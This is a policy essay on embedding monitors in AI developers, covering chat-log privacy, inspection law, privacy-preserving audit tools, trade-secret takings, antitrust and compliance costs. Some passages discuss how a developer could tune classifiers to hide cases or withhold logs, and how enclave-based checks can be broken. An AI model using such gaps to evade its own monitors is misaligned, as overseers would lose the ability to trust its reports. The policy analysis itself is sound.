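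In July the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content. They also accused OpenAI of making the data it handed over unusable for analysis. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the copyright claims as of early November.

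The order is encouraging for monitors because it suggests that an American judge will accept large-scale access to private chats if several safeguards are combined. But the plaintiffs are private parties with a particular claim, and a judge supervises them until the case ends. A permanent government monitor would have neither limit unless a statute imposed it. The allegation about search tools, if true, also shows what can go wrong when a monitor has to accept the host's answers.

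### From inspection to surveillance

Critics of Maine's tracker for lobster boats worry mostly that other officials might copy it. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could now impose continuous tracking with "no judicial oversight and no endpoint". Landmark Legal Foundation adds that nothing in Maine's rule stops the state from sharing a boat's location with the police. Investigators would find people's chats with AI much more tempting than a boat's position. A government that already had a monitor inside OpenAI might ask her to look up protesters, migrants or a journalist's sources.

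American law gives only limited protection against inspections turning into criminal investigations. In *Burger*, police officers carried out the junkyard inspection, and the Court accepted that such inspections may uncover evidence of crime. The Court has been stricter when investigators change their purpose. Under *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), officials who are looking for the cause of a fire and come to believe it was arson must get a criminal warrant before they search further for evidence to use in a prosecution. A law on AI monitors could include the same rule and also forbid the monitor to search for a named person.

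Sampling reduces the number of people affected and works well for measuring common behaviour, but it is poor at finding rare dangers. If 100 out of 20 billion conversations showed someone getting help with a biological weapon, a random sample of 20 million would contain 0.1 of them on average, and nine times out of ten the monitor would see none. She would have to start from conversations that an automated system had flagged and then read a random sample of the rest to estimate what the system had missed.

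Monitors can also collect less detail. Electronic logs in American lorries record location, but only to within about ten miles when the driver marks a trip as personal. An AI developer could keep full records of agents working on its code but record only the general category of an employee's private questions to the same model. Somebody would need to check that staff didn't mark risky work as private.

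Barring monitors from passing data to the police would address the fear of surveillance most directly. Health inspectors already work under a similar rule, a 2000 executive order that restricts federal officials who find a patient's records while overseeing a hospital from using them against that patient in an unrelated investigation. An AI law should extend the ban to immigration and intelligence agencies and protect the monitor's files from subpoenas. Otherwise, officials could still get the data from the monitor. The monitor would rarely need an exception, because developers can still report a user who seems about to kill someone.

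A future legislature could repeal any ban on sharing the data that monitors collect. US census law requires that people's answers stay confidential, but Congress lifted that protection in 1942. The following year, the Census Bureau gave officials the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry living in Washington, DC. A change like that could expose data a monitor had promised not to share, but she could not hand over data she had never collected. This is the best argument for leaving logs with the developer and giving the monitor only the answers she needs. But a government that wanted the logs badly enough could still go to the developer for them.

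### Answers without the underlying data

OpenAI used the simplest method in a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. Software classified about a million messages after removing identifying details, and none of the researchers could read them. Anthropic's Clio system is similar. It uses a model to summarise conversations, groups the summaries by topic, and drops groups too small to protect the people in them. A monitor could use such a system to estimate, without reading any chats, how often users seek help with cyberattacks.

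The company being monitored owns these systems, so it could tune a classifier to miss embarrassing cases. A monitor should be able to bring her own classifier and test it on invented conversations whose correct labels she knows. She also needs to see some real text, at least from chats that are hard for the classifier to label. The rule that drops small groups protects privacy by hiding unusual cases, but those may include the one user whose agent has broken into a hospital's computers.

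Another method, secure multiparty computation, lets parties combine secret data without showing it to each other. Each party splits its data into pieces that are meaningless on their own, and computers calculate a result from the pieces. Since 2015, Boston employers have used it to measure the city's gender pay gap without revealing their payrolls to the researchers or to one another. A regulator could use it to add up incidents across competing AI developers. It is practical for totals and averages, but running a frontier model this way would be far too slow.

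A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, can handle more demanding computations. The monitor puts in confidential test questions, the developer puts in its model, and only the agreed results come out. In 2024 Anthropic, the UK's AI safety institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with public test data and GPT-2, a small public model from 2019. The trial showed that the basic procedure works, but not that it would work with a frontier model or a live company network. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from several widely used types of enclave. An AI developer normally controls the building where its servers are, so a monitor who distrusted the developer would need to inspect the hardware too.

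With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. In 2024 researchers generated such proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. That might be fast enough for a few spot checks of whether a company is running the model it tested, but not for millions of conversations a day.

None of these methods can reveal a conversation that the company never recorded, and even a correct calculation can give a wrong answer if the logs are incomplete. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the monitor a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed or deleted an entry. The monitor would still have to inspect the systems and talk to staff to find out whether the company was logging everything.

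The methods also require a monitor to know her question in advance. They suit a regulator who wants to know how often a safeguard fails, or whether a hiring system scores women lower. They would have been less useful in the Hugging Face investigation, where the evaluators had to read the agents' messages to work out what the agents were trying to do. A sensible law would make automated answers the normal way to study users' chats, and require a monitor to record a reason before opening a chat. The law could let her freely read the logs of a developer's own agents, since this would expose fewer people's secrets.

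## The competition objection

The logs of a developer's own agents contain little about private individuals but a great deal about the business, and may reveal which training methods work, which experiments failed and when the next model is due. Companies fear that a monitor will leak such secrets, that one monitor serving several rivals could help them collude, and that the cost will hurt small companies far more than large ones. A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. For instance, sharing a few experienced evaluators among all the developers would keep costs down but give the same people access to every competitor's plans.

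### When disclosure becomes a taking

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In the United States it can also be property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking property without paying for it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). The chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The agency wanted to publish some of the data and to rely on it when rivals applied to register their own products.

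The Court held that the data were property to the extent that state law protected them as trade secrets. Whether the agency took that property depended mainly on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

- Until October 1972 the law promised nothing, so Monsanto had no good reason to expect secrecy.
- From then until September 1978 it guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. Publishing them, or using them to assess a rival's application, could be a taking unless Monsanto received adequate compensation.
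- After that, the law warned companies that the agency might publish or reuse their data. A company that submitted data anyway, in return for a valuable registration, could not complain.

During the middle period, the government could also owe a company money for using its secret to benefit another company, even without publishing it. Wills expects supervisors of AI developers to spread good safety practices from one company to the next, and some of those practices will be trade secrets. A blanket promise of confidentiality could make that work expensive, so a law on monitors should state from the start which safety findings officials may pass on. Such a promise probably wouldn't stop the work altogether. The Court found that the trial judge had been wrong to block the pesticide law, because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

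Massachusetts went further in 1996, when it ordered tobacco companies to list the ingredients of every brand in order of quantity. Officials could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". Companies had tried and failed to work out one another's formulas by chemical analysis, and the lists would have made copying much easier. In the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), two of three judges found the law unconstitutional. Judge Juan Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, thought the state was destroying the secrets behind brands worth billions for a speculative benefit. He also rejected the argument that the companies had accepted a bargain by choosing to sell in Massachusetts, because they would have received only permission to sell a legal product, whereas Monsanto had received a registration with special privileges.

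The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit for which farmers must give up part of their crop. It distinguished *Monsanto*, which concerned pesticides, as a case about hazardous products. An AI developer would argue that its model is an ordinary product like raisins, while a state would argue that it is hazardous like pesticides. After the break-ins of summer 2026, the state has the better argument for demanding information about dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards, but a much weaker one for demanding a developer's method of cleaning training data, which has little to do with the hazard.

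### A monitor who has to keep the secret

Texas demanded ingredient lists similar to those Massachusetts required but did not publish trade secrets. The tobacco companies complied and never challenged the law. This is an encouraging precedent for AI monitors, because a company keeps its rights to a trade secret when it shares the secret with someone who has a duty to protect it. It loses those rights if it publishes the secret or tells someone who has no such duty. A developer that shows its training code to an evaluator bound to secrecy still owns the secret and can sue a rival that steals it.

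That duty has to cover everyone who receives the information. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but it would not cover a private evaluator assigned by California. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* had a criminal penalty that also covered contractors, and an AI law could copy it. Public reports could describe a flaw and its seriousness without the proprietary details. Minnesota similarly makes tobacco companies report a few harmful substances and publishes the results, without requiring them to disclose the rest of the recipe.

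Placing a monitor on a company's premises also raises the property question from *Cedar Point*. In *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, Sachs (2022) interprets that ruling as allowing compulsory access that averts a risk to the public, as well as access in return for a benefit. His interpretation would help a state that does not license AI, but courts will have to decide which risks count. The Regulatory Review's *Applying the Takings Clause to Regulatory Access* (2021) reports that Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, feared the ruling could threaten even routine inspections, such as those of food and preschools.

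European law is more permissive about requiring companies to disclose trade secrets. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets leaves intact any rule that requires such disclosure to the authorities or the public in the public interest.

### xAI's challenge to California

The main test of these principles in AI so far concerns publication. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, its size and how the developer cleaned it. The law has no exemption for small companies. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a brief disclosure the next day. LawAI explains that xAI calls the law a taking of its property, both as an outright seizure and as a regulation that upsets what investors could reasonably expect. The company also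 argues that the law compels speech and is too vague.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. xAI had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. Its speech claim came closer, with Bernal seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win it, but a company must show more than that to block a law at that stage.

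xAI appealed. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The trial court has paused its own proceedings, and developers still have to comply. The state even has a free-speech organisation on its side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems.

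Bernal's ruling offers supporters of monitoring only modest reassurance. He found only that xAI had not identified any secrets, not that California may force developers to publish them. A company with a distinctive method could bring a stronger case and give the court the details under seal. But even a victory for xAI might do little to protect a developer from a monitor. According to Popular AI, xAI worries that competitors could learn from even an incomplete list which data to gather for their own models. That is a much stronger reason to limit what a monitor publishes than to limit what she sees.

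### How secrets get out anyway

A legal duty of secrecy does not prevent every leak. In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired a banker from the New York Fed, and he then obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague who still worked there. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid more than $86 million in penalties to state and federal regulators.

Hackers can also steal what a monitor has collected. In 2025 the Comptroller of the Currency disclosed that intruders had been reading its officials' emails, some of which contained sensitive details about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back on the information they sent the agency electronically. A breach at an AI monitor would give developers a credible excuse to do the same. The on-site safeguards for embedded evaluators would remove much of this risk by keeping code and logs on the developer's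 own machines.

Those safeguards are less effective against what evaluators remember. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may pick up tacit knowledge, such as how a company's engineers approach a security problem or improve an agent's performance. An evaluator can take that knowledge to a competitor without copying any files. A cooling-off period like the one for senior bank examiners, but covering more people, would at least delay the transfer. Because AI methods go out of date quickly, a delay of a year or two might remove much of the knowledge's commercial value.

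Employees can usually take the same knowledge to a competitor without delay, because California does not enforce most noncompete agreements. xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets that former xAI employees had taken with them. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. When staff move this freely, a few vetted evaluators are unlikely to be the main source of leaks. But the case also suggests that it is hard to prove a particular person took a secret. A developer that suspects an evaluator would need better protection than the right to sue, starting with a log of everything the evaluator opened.

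### One monitor, several rivals

METR looked inside four competing companies in early 2026, and a small pool of state evaluators would have to do the same. Anyone in that position raises an antitrust concern, because competitors who never speak to each other can still coordinate if they all report their plans to a common intermediary that passes them on.

The US Justice Department accused Agri Stats, a data company, of doing this for meat processors. It collected their prices, costs and production plans and sent them reports. *Recent DOJ settlements statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk* quotes the complaint, which describes these reports as "comprehensive, granular, current, and available exclusively to processors". A processor could see which of its products were cheaper than its rivals' and raise those prices. The parties proposed a settlement in May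 2026. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) notes that the case focused on the harm from the information exchange itself, whereas officials usually treat an exchange as evidence of a secret agreement.

RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, settled a related case in late 2025. Mondaq reports that the settlement stops the software from using non-public data in real time, and concludes that the legal risk is greatest when shared data are recent and detailed and lead to recommendations about price or output. As part of the remedy, a court-appointed monitor will oversee RealPage's compliance, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025). The settlement lasts seven years, though the Justice Department may end it after four.

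An AI monitor would report to a regulator or the public, not sell data to competitors. A regulator that compares developers' safeguards is doing what bank supervisors do when they examine the same subject at several banks. The danger arises when monitors pass information about one company to another. Suppose a well-meaning evaluator tells a developer that it can safely spend two more months testing because its closest rival is far from a release. She has removed the developer's reason to hurry, and both companies may now slow down or keep their prices high. Evaluators should never discuss one company's release dates, prices or computing plans with another.

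Under federal guidance written for health care but widely used elsewhere, a survey was normally acceptable if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and none accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023. WilmerHale's *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage* (2026) explains that companies now have to infer the limits from cases like these. The old rule would not have suited frontier AI well anyway, because with only four or five leading developers, a well-informed reader could often guess whose figures lay behind an average.

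Company mergers offer a better model. Before a deal closes, each side may put sensitive information in a "clean room", an isolated space that records who enters and lets no material out. Charnock and colleagues cite clean rooms as a security precedent, but the same principle could also limit coordination. Each developer would have its own evaluators, who would not discuss their work with evaluators at a rival. A small group at the regulator would compare the findings and decide what to tell developers. It might warn all of them that a certain kind of test environment leaks, without naming the company where evaluators found the problem. But separate teams would require more evaluators, and there are already too few.

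*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) analyses a riskier arrangement, in which developers each agree with the same "mutual auditor" to pause some research if a model fails the auditor's tests. When competitors agree to produce less, courts often condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. The paper suggests that an independent auditor and objective tests might help persuade a court to weigh them. But a pause that the law requires would not violate antitrust law, so on this point a mandate is safer for developers than a voluntary scheme.

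Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), however, state law would shield private companies from federal antitrust claims over such a pause only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises it. An order from California's Office of Emergency Services would meet that test more easily than private advice from an evaluator.

### What audit rules did to small companies

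Some compliance costs barely depend on a company's size, so they take a larger share of a small company's income. Economists have plenty of data on this from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check the assessment. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that in 2004 companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion.

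Audits were relatively expensive for small companies before the act, too, so that comparison does not isolate its effect. Peter Iliev used a better one in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). Companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors could delay complying, so he compared companies just below that threshold with companies just above it. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, as intended. But they paid more for audits, and on balance compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

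In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below the size threshold from the auditor's check, which spared them the cost. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that exempt companies had generally corrected their published accounts at a higher rate than the others. Before the 2010 exemption, some companies had already been changing their behaviour to stay small. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found that companies near the threshold invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders. An AI developer might similarly hold its research spending at $99 million or move some of it to a subsidiary, so a law should count the spending of the whole corporate group.

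*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), by Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, used this habit of staying just below thresholds to estimate how much companies would give up to avoid regulation. It put the total cost of various disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of market value for the median listed company, but concluded that rising regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed American companies.

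### Vendors and apps after the GDPR

Most of the GDPR applies to companies of every size, so it is a closer parallel to a universal mandate. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU users. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect faded by the end of the year but lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

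The effect on apps looks more severe. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and three other economists, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and finds that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The law's effect is hard to separate completely from other changes in the market, because the law took effect everywhere in the EU at once and the store is global. But the fall in new apps is worrying, because nobody can tell beforehand which new apps will succeed.

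These figures probably overstate what monitors would do to competition in AI. The GDPR restricts how companies use data, whereas a monitor only watches. Some of the apps may also have depended on practices that the law was meant to end. In bank supervision, which is closer to what AI developers would face, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found that banks that got more attention from examiners did not grow more slowly. Still, the GDPR studies are a good reason not to impose the same duties on a start-up as on Google.

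### What a resident team would cost

Suppose a developer has to pay for 15 to 20 monitors, roughly the number at each of the largest American banks, at $400,000 a year each. The salary is an assumption, and a developer might pay the same people considerably more. At that salary, the team would cost $6 million to $8 million a year. That is 6% to 8% of a $100 million research budget, the level at which AB 1 would require a developer to host evaluators, but less than 0.1% of a $10 billion budget.

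A smaller team would reduce the burden on the $100 million developer, which has fewer systems to check. Three monitors would cost it $1.2 million, or 1.2% of its budget. The state could also charge developers in proportion to their research spending. If five developers spent $10 billion each and five spent $100 million each, all with full teams of 20, the total bill would be $80 million, or about 0.16% of their combined spending. Each large developer would pay about $15.8 million and each small one about $158,000.

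Charnock and colleagues expect that hosting would also take up the time of developers' engineers, lawyers, security staff and managers, although much of the work resembles taking on a new employee. They suggest using standard contracts and having one employee coordinate the assessment. Both would particularly help a small developer without a large legal department.

The leading developers have more to lose from delay. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 shortly before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball argues that developers recoup a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week matters. If a new model would earn $10 billion a year, a three-week delay would put about $580 million of revenue at risk, more than 70 times the annual cost of a team of 20. The actual loss would be smaller, because many customers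 would keep paying for the previous model.

Delay therefore partly offsets the advantage that large developers get from spreading fixed costs. It also makes the timing of checks matter more to them than the monitors' pay. An evaluator who has followed a model through training should need less time at the end than a tester who first sees it shortly before release.

### A monitor for everyone

The sums look very different for a universal mandate. The United States has about 6 million companies with employees. If one in five uses AI, which is probably an underestimate by now, the mandate would cover 1.2 million companies, before counting schools, charities and public agencies. Most of them would not need a frontier specialist, so the table uses a cost of $150,000 a year per monitor.

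| Time at each company | Monitors needed | Total cost per year | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-time | 600,000 | $90 billion | $75,000 |
| One day a fortnight | 120,000 | $18 billion | $15,000 |
| One day a year | About 5,500 | About $800 million | About $700 |

A hospital could easily afford $15,000 a year, but a two-person firm that drafts invoices with a chatbot might pay far more for the monitor than for the software. There are also too few qualified people. Federal and state workplace-safety agencies together have had about 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million workplaces. Monitoring even one day a fortnight would require about 65 times that many people. Teams of 20 at a dozen frontier developers would need 240. That is still a lot of experts, but higher pay and a few years of training could plausibly produce them.

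AI could do some of the checking, and Ball expects it to make continuous audits possible. Someone would still have to check the AI's work, a problem the Hugging Face investigators also had.

One day a year might be affordable, but it would only allow a brief inspection. A monitor who visits a clinic for a day can check whether staff review the AI's notes before the notes enter a patient's record, but can't follow how the system changes over the next 12 months. Monitors would do better to skip the invoice-drafting firms and spend several days at riskier users such as clinics and lenders.

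### Do the leading developers want a moat?

Critics suspect that the leading developers support such laws to keep smaller competitors out, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit law, and OpenAI has backed federal audits. Ball adds that Google has also signalled support for the broad idea of licensed private auditors. In an earlier case, the big Chicago meatpackers came to support federal inspection in 1906 because it would reassure foreign buyers, and the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that they also wanted it to burden smaller competitors. But they objected to paying for it, and Congress agreed to fund the inspectors from taxes.

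Mowshowitz's reply to this criticism holds for exempt start-ups, which pay nothing for a monitor while their largest rivals pay for one and risk delays. A developer just above AB 1's threshold lacks this advantage, so its share of the fees matters a great deal.

The objection is stronger against voluntary certification. Ball predicts that uncertified developers would struggle to get insurance and that few large corporations would buy AI from them. He considers this an advantage, because it would give developers a reason to stay certified even if no law required it. But it could also force a legally exempt start-up to pay for an audit designed for companies like OpenAI. California and Connecticut could reduce this pressure by offering small developers a cheaper certificate for models with limited capabilities.

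The leading developers' lobbying does not look like a simple attempt to exclude small companies. OpenAI supported annual audits in Illinois, where it can choose its auditor, but objected to the Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months. It seems to want predictable, acceptable rules, ideally the same ones everywhere, and could get them through a federal law that stops states from adding stricter audits. Legislators should therefore examine who appoints the auditor and which state laws a federal bill would override, even when the bill exempts every small company.
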